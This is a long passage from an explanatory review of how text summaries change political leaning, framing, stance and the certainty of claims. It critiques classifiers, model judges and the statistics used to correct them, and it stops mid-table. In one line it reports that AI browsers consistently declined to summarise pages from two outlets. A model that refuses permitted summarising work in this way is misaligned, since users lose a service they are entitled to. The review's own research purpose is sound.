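The labels can also differ because the classifier makes different mistakes on short texts than on long ones. The results for XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, look like an example. The classifier judged 52.0 percent of these summaries to be further right than their articles and only 8.8 percent to be further left. In 37.8 percent of cases, it labeled the article left and the summary right, the largest possible shift in that direction. The same shift occurred in 7.4 percent of cases in CNN/DailyMail, which has longer summaries.

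The stance distance for XSum is 1.04, which is worse than the 0.89 expected from labelling both texts at random with the three labels equally likely. The classifier may tend to label isolated sentences like these summaries as right-leaning. That is more plausible than BBC journalists having turned more than a third of a large sample of left-leaning and other articles into right-leaning sentences. The classifier was trained on full articles, which averaged between 426 and 804 words depending on the outlet, and its advantage over other models was greatest on long and formal texts.

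Length probably doesn't fully explain the shift. The XSum articles are British, and the classifier was trained on American political news. The direction of the shift also varied between systems that summarised the same articles. BRIO's summaries moved right in 48.8 percent of cases and left in 12.2 percent, while PEGASUS's moved right in 23.6 percent and left in 31.4 percent.

To help separate the effect of length from the effect of summarising, researchers could also label random excerpts from the source articles, each as long as a typical summary. If the excerpts drift to the right as much as the summaries do, the drift is little evidence that the summariser changes stance. People could also label a sample of the summaries to estimate b in the formula above.

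### How accurately models assign leaning

Much research on political leaning relies on AllSides, a website that rates the politics of American news. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) uses 34,737 articles from the site, published by 73 outlets and labelled left, centre or right. Only 3.1 percent had a different label from their outlet. The paper treats the labels as judgments of individual articles, but *Do You Think It's Biased?* (2021) cautions that AllSides ratings reflect the outlet more than the article.

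Either way, a classifier can score well on such data by recognising an outlet's writing style. It would then have little evidence to use once a language model has rewritten the article as a summary. Baly and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the names of authors and outlets and by testing on outlets that the classifier had not seen in training. In *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a classifier that separated left from right with an F1 of 0.938 on its own dataset was only 75.4 percent accurate on 99 articles from two other outlets.

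The centre label is also a problem because in this dataset it means centrist politics, which the researchers distinguish from having no political bias. A summary stripped of all opinion therefore fits none of the labels, but a classifier must still assign it one.

Large language models do poorly on these labels. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 12,000 AllSides articles, with equal numbers from each category, and gave the models a few labelled examples. Guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48.0 percent of the time (kappa 0.22), GPT-5 47.5 percent, and the worst, Ministral 3 14B, 33.5 percent. The commercial models all labelled too many articles centre. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but even a better model cannot recover a label that depends on the outlet if the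 text gives no sign of it.

The researchers also had the models summarise 1,000 articles in about 100 tokens each and used Gemini 3 Pro to label the summaries. When the models were told to be faithful, Gemini's label matched the article's AllSides label for 38 to 44 percent of summaries. Gemini did not do much better on full articles in the first experiment, where its kappa of 0.205 corresponds to an accuracy of about 47 percent. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that summarising accounted for only a small part of the mismatch. A fairer test would compare Gemini's label for each summary with its label for the full article.

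Gemini did detect political leanings that a summariser had added on purpose. When Kennedy and colleagues asked Grok 4 for left-leaning summaries, Gemini labelled 95.3 percent of them left, and when they asked for right-leaning ones, it labelled 83.4 percent right. A hundred tokens can evidently carry a clear political signal. The researchers suggest that the original articles were less pointed than summaries written to be biased.

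Models agree better with labels in some other datasets. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports accuracies of 70.7 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 70.1 percent for Gemma4-31B on news articles labelled left, neutral or right. One likely reason for the better agreement is that these labels rate each article's slant. However, the figures are not strictly comparable with the AllSides results, because they come from the best of several prompts and accuracy depends on how common each label is.

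The choice of labeller can even reverse a conclusion. Kennedy and colleagues found that summaries collapsed toward the centre, but *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports that 13 open models included too little centrist content and too much partisan content when summarising several articles at once. Kennedy and colleagues used Gemini as the labeller, while the other study used a small BERT classifier trained to predict the leaning of news. The models and summarising tasks also differed, but both labellers need to be tried on the same summaries before either finding can be treated as a property of language models.

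### Stance toward a named target

Even an accurate label of political leaning may not measure what the shelter author cares about. The author opposes one council's plan. A summary could call the plan sensible and still sound left-leaning because it talks about homelessness. A label would have to record the stance toward the plan to detect this change.

Someone must choose the target of a stance before labelling it. A long article may take positions on several targets, and the list of targets should come from the source. If a labeller takes it from the summary, the comparison will leave out any position that the summary omitted. The labeller also needs a way to mark a target as missing. Otherwise a summary that never mentions the target gets the same neutral label as one that weighs both sides of it.

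The labelling instructions in *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) define a news article as supportive of an issue if it has a favourable tone, emphasises supportive quotations and mostly uses positive language. A neutral article balances supportive and critical quotations. Under this definition, a reporter can take a side by selecting quotations, and a summary of a neutral article can become oppositional if it keeps only the critics' quotations. The label is therefore sensitive to omission, but it does not separate stances the writer endorses from stances the writer only reports.

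The distinction matters for summary D, which reports the author's opposition to the plan without endorsing that opposition. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions that count a text as neutral if it merely reports information. A labeller who followed them strictly could call D neutral, and the comparison would then penalise the best of the five summaries. It would be better to ask labellers what position the summary attributes to the author.

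In one of the most recent tests, Li and colleagues ran models on 3,006 items from VAST, a dataset of English online comments with stance labels for a wide range of topics. GPT-5.6 was right on 78.5 percent of the items and Claude Sonnet 5 on 74.8 percent. These figures probably underestimate what the models can do, because the researchers turned off extended reasoning and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 items per request. However, Qwen2.5-7B, a much older and smaller model, reached 79.3 percent after training on the dataset. Some of the remaining errors may well reflect how the annotators applied the labels.

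If the earlier assumptions held, about 36 percent of unchanged pairs would appear to change at an accuracy of 78.5 percent on both source and summary. Stance labels are therefore more trustworthy than AllSides leaning labels, but a raw success rate would still be misleading.

The wording of the target also affects accuracy. On a second dataset, of Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 had an average F1 of 78.0 when the target was a noun phrase and 70.7 when it was a full claim. "The closure plan" should therefore be a safer target than "the council should reject the closure plan". It is also less confusing, because with the second target an author who opposes the plan is labelled as in favour.

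Comments usually express opinions more openly than news does. In 2022 the POLITICS classifier, after training on each task, scored an F1 of 76.7 on the comments in VAST but only 51.9 on the stance of whole news articles toward people and organisations. Current models appear to be much better at labelling news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's labels with a human annotator's on 25 articles and 75 summaries. The two agreed on 92 percent of labels for stance toward Democrats, 82 percent for stance toward Republicans and 80 percent for ideology on a five-point scale.

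Models can also label stance in short texts, at least when they express a clear opinion. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had language models respond to politicians' social media posts and used Gemma-3-27B to label whether each response supported the post. Human annotators accepted the label for 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments on quoted posts. The researchers also examined 90 responses from cases where different ways of prompting a model had produced conflicting stances. Only three had a wrong label, but 22 expressed agreement or disagreement weakly or with qualifications.

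Weak stances are hard to separate from neutral ones, so the assumption that both wrong labels are equally likely fails. On the Chinese conversations, 620 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors involved the neutral label, and only 35 confused support with opposition. If the same pattern holds for news and its summaries, a move between "against" and "neutral" is weak evidence that the summary changed the stance, while a move from "against" to "for" is much stronger evidence. The main exception is a truly neutral source, which the labeller may mark "against" while marking an equally neutral summary "for". Researchers should therefore report the share of summaries that switched between "for" and "against" separately from the success rate, and have people read those summaries first.

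## Framing added, framing removed, and whether a neutral summary is faithful

A stance label requires a target, but much framing has none. When the BBC covered a study of mislabelled meat in South Africa, the human-written summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had ended up in burgers and sausages. A summarisation system instead described a "growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". Neither version is for or against anyone, so comparing their stance labels would show no difference. But the second presents the event as a scandal and omits which animals the meat came from.

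The pair comes from *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), which measures how often summaries impose an interpretation in this way. Counting these cases requires detecting framing, and each available method covers only some of framing's possible effects.

### Detecting framing

The simplest detectors count loaded words. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, used a lexicon that rates words for valence (how positive or negative they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Their metric has four steps:

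1. Discard every word in the summary that also appears in a neutral summary written by an expert.
2. Of the remaining words, keep those with a valence above 0.65 or below 0.35.
3. Add up their arousal scores.
4. Average the totals over all the summaries in the test set.

The first step is needed because a loaded word like "riot" is fair if there was a riot. To check the metric, Lee and colleagues asked people which summary was more biased in each of 50 pairs. They chose annotators from outside the United States who considered themselves unbiased about US political parties. The majority agreed with the metric on 80 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

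Because the metric adds scores instead of averaging them, longer texts tend to score higher. It also counts only the loaded words a summary adds, so it would not penalise summary C for saying that closing the shelter would "affect" forty people. And it would not detect slant that comes from the order of the facts.

Language models can detect framing beyond single words, but they too are best at spotting loaded words. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu asked three models to identify the framing edits in news articles before trying to undo them. The models' F1 was 0.39 to 0.60 for evaluative words, 0.19 to 0.31 for changes in the order of information, and 0 to 0.42 for grammar that makes an actor more or less prominent. They identified both the type and the direction of the framing correctly in only 13 to 31 percent of the edited articles.

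The best of the three, Kimi-K2.6, also flagged framing in 75 percent of the unedited articles. Some of those flags may be correct, since ordinary news is framed too. Any test that treats real articles as an unframed baseline will count such correct flags as errors.

### Framing in 15,499 summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi treated framing as a yes-or-no label. A summary counts as framed if it presents the event through an identifiable interpretive lens, for example by using evaluative wording, assigning responsibility or emphasising one aspect. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano) each labelled 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, and each summary received the majority label. The summaries came from 27 systems, ranging from BART and GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude.

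A linguistics expert then labelled 320 randomly chosen summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases. The kappa between the jury and the experts was 0.616, just high enough to count as substantial agreement.

After a correction for the jury's errors, about 53 percent of the human-written summaries of political news counted as framed, as did 31 percent of those on health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many did in health and science. Smaller models often scored below the human rate. The researchers attribute this partly to bad writing, because a garbled summary may have no clear interpretation to detect.

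Within a model family, the larger versions framed slightly less (correlation -0.44), so size is probably not the cause of the framing. Training seems to matter more. Models trained on XSum framed 8 to 19 percentage points less than the same models without that training. Training on XSum teaches a model to write like the BBC, so some of the framing in other models' summaries may just be a different house style.

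Framed texts reportedly averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, which is puzzling in a dataset of one-sentence summaries. Either some systems wrote far more than a sentence or the unit is not words. The correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so length cannot explain much of the result.

### Correcting the jury's errors

The experts agreed with 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels. They also judged 16.3 percent of the summaries that the jury had called unframed to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore replaced each "framed" label with 0.778 and each "not framed" label with 0.163, then averaged. If r is the share of a system's summaries that the jury called framed:

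framing rate = 0.778 × r + 0.163 × (1 − r)

A raw rate of 60 percent becomes 0.467 + 0.065 = 0.532, or 53.2 percent. Every corrected rate falls between 16.3 and 77.8 percent. A higher raw rate always gives a higher corrected rate, so the formula cannot change the order of the systems. The paper mentions small changes in ranking after the correction, which must have another cause.

The two weights are averages over summaries from many systems, so they are wrong for any system that frames much more or much less than average. If a system never framed anything, all the jury's "framed" labels on its summaries would be mistakes and should have a weight of 0 instead of 0.778.

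A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose the jury detects 80 percent of framed summaries and correctly clears 82 percent of unframed ones. (With about 45 percent of the sample truly framed, these error rates come close to reproducing both weights and the kappa.)

| True framing rate | Jury's raw rate | Rate after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0% | 27.4% |
| 20% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
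| 45% | 45.9% | 44.5% |
| 70% | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 65.5% |

The correction pulls every system's rate toward the sample average. Two systems with true rates of 20 and 70 percent appear to differ by 19 points instead of 50. For both, the corrected rate is further from the true rate than the jury's raw rate.

Epidemiologists have had a better formula since 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and specificity (the share of negative cases it clears), which do not depend on how common framing is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it in this form:

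true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the system at 30.4 percent, this gives (0.304 + 0.82 − 1) / 0.62 = 0.20, which is correct. For the human-written summaries, the corrected rates of 53 percent for politics and 31 percent for health and science imply raw rates of about 60 and 24 percent. With the error rates assumed here, the same method gives true rates of about 67 and 10 percent. The difference between the two subjects in BBC writers' summaries may therefore be much larger than in the published figures.

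*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this estimator's variance scales with the inverse square of the denominator, which makes the variance about 2.6 times as large in this example. The same paper warns that using one set of error rates for every model biases the comparison if the judge makes more mistakes on some models than on others. That could easily happen here, since the researchers suspect that framing is harder to detect in badly written summaries.

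The 320 summaries that the experts checked were all written by models, so nobody has measured the jury's errors on the human-written summaries used as the baseline. Some of the larger models probably used framing more often than BBC journalists, but the size of the difference is unknown. None of the 27 systems is current.

### Changes in tone

*Frame In, Frame Out* labels only the summary, so it cannot show whether the summariser added the framing or copied it from the article. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) labels both the source and the summary. It uses GPT-4o-mini to classify each text as positive, neutral or negative, then counts the summaries whose label differs from the source's. The paper calls this a framing change, though it is a change in sentiment.

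Four small or old models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. The tone changed in 14.5 to 34.5 percent of the review summaries, depending on the model, and in 21.9 to 26.2 percent of the interview summaries.

Much of this may be labelling error. When the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's labels for 500 reviews against the star ratings, 92 percent were correct. If it were equally accurate on summaries and its errors were independent, 15 percent of unchanged pairs would get different labels, by the formula for expected agreement in the previous section. Three of the four models scored between 14.5 and 16 percent on reviews, about the rate expected if they had never changed the tone. Only Phi-3-mini, at 34.5 percent, is clearly above that. The same comparison can't be made for interviews because there is no accuracy figure for them.

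The paper's own example is also doubtful. In it, a customer likes several things about a tablet but is "disappointed" and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, though both mention the return. A reader could reasonably call both negative.

Almost all the changes were to or from neutral. For the interviews, at most 0.8 percent of summaries turned positive framing into negative or the reverse. Between 8.9 and 13.1 percent turned negative framing into neutral, and between 7.3 and 8.6 percent turned neutral framing into negative, so the summaries were only slightly milder overall than the interviews.

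### Slant in AI browsers

Xia and colleagues compared summaries with their sources on a much larger scale, using publicly available tools. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American news outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026 they summarised each article using the built-in feature in three browsers: Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. All three produced valid summaries for 13,777 of the articles, giving 41,331 summaries. The sample excludes Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

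GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It agreed with a human annotator 80 percent of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (79 percent), but its F1, averaged over the five labels, was only 0.47. Most disagreements were by one point, but a summary that tones down a moderately slanted article also shifts by only one point.

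On average, 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning articles got a less slanted summary. Of the neutral articles, 94.7 percent got a neutral summary. However, the browsers differed a great deal. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the study's label counts, show how many fewer summaries than articles were slanted.

| Browser | Left-leaning articles toned down | Right-leaning articles toned down | Fall in left-leaning texts | Fall in right-leaning texts |
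|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 34% | 53% | 25% | 48% |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Comet | 21% | 19% | 9% | 0.3% |

The falls in the totals are smaller partly because some neutral articles got slanted summaries. The totals are also a fairer measure of the overall effect, because labeling errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the first two columns they can't, so if GPT-5.2 wrongly labels the summary of a slanted article neutral, it simply counts as toned down. Measured by the totals, Edge removed a lot of slant and Comet removed hardly any. Comet toned down 19 percent of right-leaning articles, but the number of right-leaning texts only fell from 2,477 to 2,469.

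Edge was the browser that changed the slant most, but it would have come first in a test of factual consistency. The source supported 88.3 percent of the sentences in Edge's summaries, compared with 83.4 percent for Comet and 76.6 percent for Chrome.

The effect also differed by party. Across the three browsers, 41.2 percent of articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary, compared with only 22.6 percent of articles critical of them. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 34.9 and 33.3 percent. After reading 20 articles and their summaries, the researchers suggested that praise often takes the form of favourable emphasis or one-sided quotation, which summaries easily omit, while criticism is more often the substance of the article and so is kept. That would explain some of the gap without any political bias in the summariser.

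This does not fully explain Edge's summaries. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes replaced "concise" with "neutral". It did so for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones. In one case, Comet wrote that an article "argues that" blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that it "discusses whether" he is responsible. Edge later mentioned an argument, but its opening presented the article's conclusion as a topic of discussion.

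Summaries can also be more alarming than the original article. About 12 percent of articles that expressed no fear got a summary that did, often because the summary dropped hedges and context. One article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. The summaries kept the same facts but put the outbreak first, and the fear rating went up.

### Whether the findings conflict

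Pastorino and Moosavi found that models often use more framing than people do, while Xia and colleagues found that summaries usually have less slant than their sources. Both findings can be true. Suppose 80 percent of the articles are framed, compared with 65 percent of the model's summaries and 53 percent of the human ones. The model has then removed framing relative to the articles but added it relative to the human summaries.

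The studies also measured different things. "Growing scandal" is framing, but it is neither left nor right, so it would probably score as centrist on the browser study's scale. One study used older systems that summarised BBC articles in a sentence or so, and the other used 2026 products on American political news, much of it from partisan outlets. Neither study labelled the article, the human summary and the model summary with the same instrument, which would be necessary to compare the results properly.

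The two studies found that summaries changed the tone of the source at similar rates. In the browser study, 34.8 percent of negative articles got a summary that was not negative, and 8.8 percent of the other articles got a negative one. These are about 17 and 4.5 percent of all summaries, so the tone changed in roughly 22 percent. Alessa and colleagues found a change in 21.9 to 26.2 percent of summaries of news interviews, although they used three labels instead of two. The studies differ more in the direction of the change. The browser summaries were milder than the source almost four times as often as they were more negative, while for the interviews the ratio was between 1.1 and 1.8 to 1.

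### Preserve, neutralise or attribute

Whether removing slant is an improvement depends on what a summary is for. *P3SUM* holds that a faithful summary keeps the source author's perspective. This is hard to dispute for the shelter passage, because its author wrote it to call for the plan's rejection. A similar case can be made for news. Xia and colleagues, who mostly treat less slant as desirable, acknowledge that emphasis and tone convey how urgent or important an event is. Some scholars they cite also argue that these choices make a journalist's perspective easier to see.

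Lee and colleagues wanted summaries to neutralise slant. They argue that slanted news increases polarisation, and that websites showing several outlets side by side leave readers to separate fact from framing themselves. They collected 3,564 sets of three articles about the same event, one each from a left, a centre and a right outlet. Each set came with a neutral summary by an expert at AllSides, and they trained a model to write similar summaries.

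Some evidence suggests that readers welcome the removal of framing. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had language models rewrite liberal headlines. When the rewriting changed the ideological framing, conservatives trusted the headlines more and were more willing to engage with them, and liberals did not react against them. An earlier experiment with a weaker intervention had no effect on human readers, although it worked on readers simulated by six models. Model judges may therefore overrate attempts to remove bias. Neither experiment establishes whether readers still learned what the outlet was arguing.

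The two sides partly address different tasks. *NeuS* merges three articles that disagree, so the summary has no single author's position to preserve. *P3SUM* summarises one article at a time. A summary of an opinion piece that leaves out the opinion is incomplete, even if it is described as neutral. The difficult case is a single news report that leans to one side through its choice of facts and words but never states a position.

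Neutralising is also hard, though a neutral label is easy to get. When Kennedy and colleagues asked nine models for centrist summaries, Gemini labelled 89 to 97 percent of each model's output as centre. Specific framing is harder to undo. When the models in Liu's experiment correctly identified the type and direction of the framing, they still reversed only 7.1 percent of the edits. *When Bigger Isn't Better* reports that prompts meant to reduce bias worked for some models and not others, and that no method it tried corrected the sentiment toward the people and organisations in the news. Default summaries may also be slanted, as *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) found that they leaned liberal on contested American issues.

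Lee and colleagues' system produced the least loaded language of any they tested, but it scored lower on an automatic factuality metric than a version with simpler training (46 against 58.5 percent). In one of their examples, the sources report that Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had requested documents from 81 people and organisations. The system's summary is neutral in tone but names the wrong committee. The researchers advise showing such summaries alongside the original articles, which would let readers catch both the error and the slant that the summary removed.

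A third option is to report the stance and attribute it, as summary D does: "The author wants the council to reject the plan because forty people would lose shelter." For texts that state a position, this seems the best of the three, because it tells the reader what the author thinks, as the first side wants, while the summary itself stays neutral, as the second side wants.

Attribution has limits, though. A news report that states no position gives the summariser nothing to attribute, except through a sentence like "the article quotes only opponents of the plan", which requires its own judgment. The choice of verb also matters, since "the author points out" implies that a statement is true and "the author claims" does not. Attribution can also introduce errors. In a close reading of 880 sentences from browser summaries, Xia and colleagues found 163 that the source contradicted or did not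 support, and 51 of those were attribution errors. Typically, two people had said different things and the summary attributed both statements to both people.

### How a label comparison fails summary D

Labelling instructions that treat reported views as neutral put summary D at a disadvantage. The browser study, for example, instructed GPT-5.2 to ignore views that the author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". The author of a summary is the summariser, so the shelter author's opposition counts when the model rates the passage but not when it rates D, which only reports it.

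Suppose a labeller follows that rule when labelling stance toward the closure plan, which the passage opposes. The table adds summary F, which states the author's opinion as fact.

| Summary | Position in its own voice | Position it attributes to the author | Comparison with the source's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: The plan would save money and affect forty people. | neutral | none | changed |
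| D: The author wants the council to reject the plan. | neutral | against | changed |
| F: Closing the shelter is indefensible. | against | none | kept |

Under a measure like the success rate in *P3SUM*, D would fail and F would pass. C and D would get the same score, although a reader of C can't tell what the author wants. A study that treats less slant as an improvement would instead count both C and D as successes. Neither score distinguishes a summary that reports the author's position from one that loses it.

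GPT-5.2 evidently did not apply the rule to every attributed view, because browser summaries routinely attribute their content to the article, and most summaries of slanted articles still got a slanted label. But the published percentages don't separate summaries like D, which leave the reader as well informed as before, from summaries like C, which do not, and both kinds may account for some of the reported reduction in slant.

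Separating them takes two questions instead of one: what position the summary expresses in its own voice, and what position it attributes to the author. A summary preserves the author's view if either answer matches the source, and it is neutral if the first answer is neutral. D is neutral and preserves the author's view, C is only neutral, and F only preserves the author's view. The browser study's data are public, so researchers could apply these questions to a sample of its toned-down summaries and find out how many still state the article's position.

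## Hedges, obligations and the strength of claims

If an author calls the closure of a shelter indefensible and tells the council to reject the plan, the summary "The author has some doubts about closing the shelter" loses most of the position's force. A stance check would still accept it, because it correctly shows that the author opposes the closure.

### Certainty, obligation and scope

Certainty is how sure the writer sounds that something is true. Obligation is how firmly the writer calls for an action, and scope is how many people, places or times a claim covers. Each can change while the other two stay the same:

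| | Weaker | Shelter passage | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The closure may put forty people on the street. | The closure would put forty people on the street. | The closure is certain to put forty people on the street. |
| Obligation | The council should consider rejecting the plan. | The council should reject the plan. | The council must reject the plan. |
| Scope | The closure would put some people on the street. | The closure would put forty people on the street. | Closing night shelters puts people on the street. |

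In these terms, summary E ("The plan to close the night shelter may have drawbacks") lowers the certainty and drops the obligation.

An entailment check accepts a summary sentence that is weaker than the source and, if it is strict, rejects one that is stronger. A summariser can strengthen a claim just by deleting words. Leaving "may" out of "may cause cancer", or "in mice" out of a result about mice, produces a claim that the source does not support. This mistake is easy to make because summarisers delete words all the time.

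Scope can be hard to judge even for a perfect entailment model. "Children like sweets" is a generic, which describes a category without using a word like "all" or "most". It could mean that some, most or all children like sweets, and whether it follows from "most children in the study liked sweets" depends on which meaning is chosen.

### Broader conclusions in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether chatbots broaden scientific conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. Half the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

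The study began in January 2024 with four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers added ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, bringing the total to ten.

Two experts coded every text. They called its conclusions generalised if the reported results included any of the following, and restricted otherwise:

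- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense ("lowers the risk" rather than "lowered the risk")
- a recommendation to act

A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, which is high for a judgment about language.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries had generalised conclusions. For prompts that simply asked for a summary, the last two columns count the summaries that broadened a restricted conclusion and those that narrowed a generalised one.

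| Model | Generalised, simple prompt | Generalised, accuracy prompt | Broadened | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 | 14 | 3 |

The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, but it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models that received it (odds ratio 1.90, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception.

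The paper describes its odds ratios as "times more likely", which readers can easily mistake for a ratio of shares. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39, but its share of generalised conclusions was about four and a half times that of the abstracts (89 percent against 20 percent). For all models and abstracts combined, the odds ratio was 2.

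Peters and Chin-Yee report that no Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. This fits Claude 2, which broadened 10 of 200 conclusions and narrowed 13, better than it fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 and narrowed 2. If broadening and narrowing were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 22 to 2 would occur about four times in 100,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also doubled the number of generalised conclusions, and its results were almost the same as those of ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralise. The newer Claude models did broaden conclusions, though less often than most of their rivals.

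A larger problem with the coding is that "generalised" comes close to meaning "in the present tense". A generic is in the present tense by the paper's definition, and a recommendation usually is too. In the detailed counts for the older models, the number of broadened summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense for all eight combinations of model and prompt.

The headline figures count these switches equally, although some matter much more than others. In a minor case from the paper, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer in the abstract and "is associated" with it in the summary. In a more serious case, a trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the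 doses and the 26-week limit.

For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Press officers or journalists might have generalised more than these experts did.

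### Certainty in newer models

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty directly, using newer models. They gave a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, an original and a rewritten text without identifying which was which, and asked it to choose the text that expressed its main finding with more certainty. They ran each comparison twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and counted contradictory answers as a tie.

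Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 74.8 percent of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news, and raised it in 49.6 percent. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 percent and raised it in 31.7 percent. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1 percent, but lowered it about twice as often as it increased it. The same judge found a change in 23.9 percent of news versions by human writers, though those writers had a different task.

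In tests on 500 whole abstracts, which included summarising, the judge matched each finding to its counterpart in the output. Five models changed the certainty of 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the matched findings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most lopsided, raising certainty 11.3 times as often as it lowered it. Claude's relatively good record on generalisation therefore doesn't seem to extend to certainty.

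People find these comparisons hard too. When 129 annotators compared pairs of single sentences, their agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for many raters. The judge's correlation with the average human rating was 0.47, against 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge is thus at least as good as a single annotator, though single annotators are not very reliable. Nobody has yet checked the whole-abstract version against human ratings.

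Researchers have found conflicting effects of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 percent, and they recommend that setting. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting led to more changes in certainty, mostly upwards. The two studies used different models and measures, so a low temperature is not a dependable remedy.

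In medicine, a lost hedge can change a patient's treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise clinical documents for doctors taking over a patient's care. For each condition that remained in a summary, they compared how certain it sounded there and in the original document. With a basic prompt, 43 to 46 percent of these conditions kept their original level of certainty, and 38 to 42 percent were stated as definite. When the prompt included an instruction to preserve hedges, 56 to 63 percent kept their original level.

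BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, was about 82 percent with either prompt, so it did not reflect the improvement. The true rates are uncertain because software labelled the source documents, and only 82 percent of the labels that people checked were correct.

A source may have lost some hedges before anyone summarises it. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed as common as before. Editing by language models could explain the drop, but the timing alone does not prove it.

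### The paired audit

A model judge has to detect one changed qualifier among many harmless changes in wording. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested this in November 2026 by planting a single edit in each of 80 short passages. Forty edits changed a modal verb (such as "may" to "will"), 29 changed a frequency or quantity ("often" to "always") and 11 changed precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent").

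Four judges compared each altered passage with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning. They did this under three conditions:

- Bare: the planted edit was the only change.
- Rewrite: another model call had reworded everything except the edited sentence, which stayed the same word for word.
- Checklist: the passage was the same rewrite, but the prompt told the judge to check qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causal claims.

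Every approval was a mistake. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge approved.

| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
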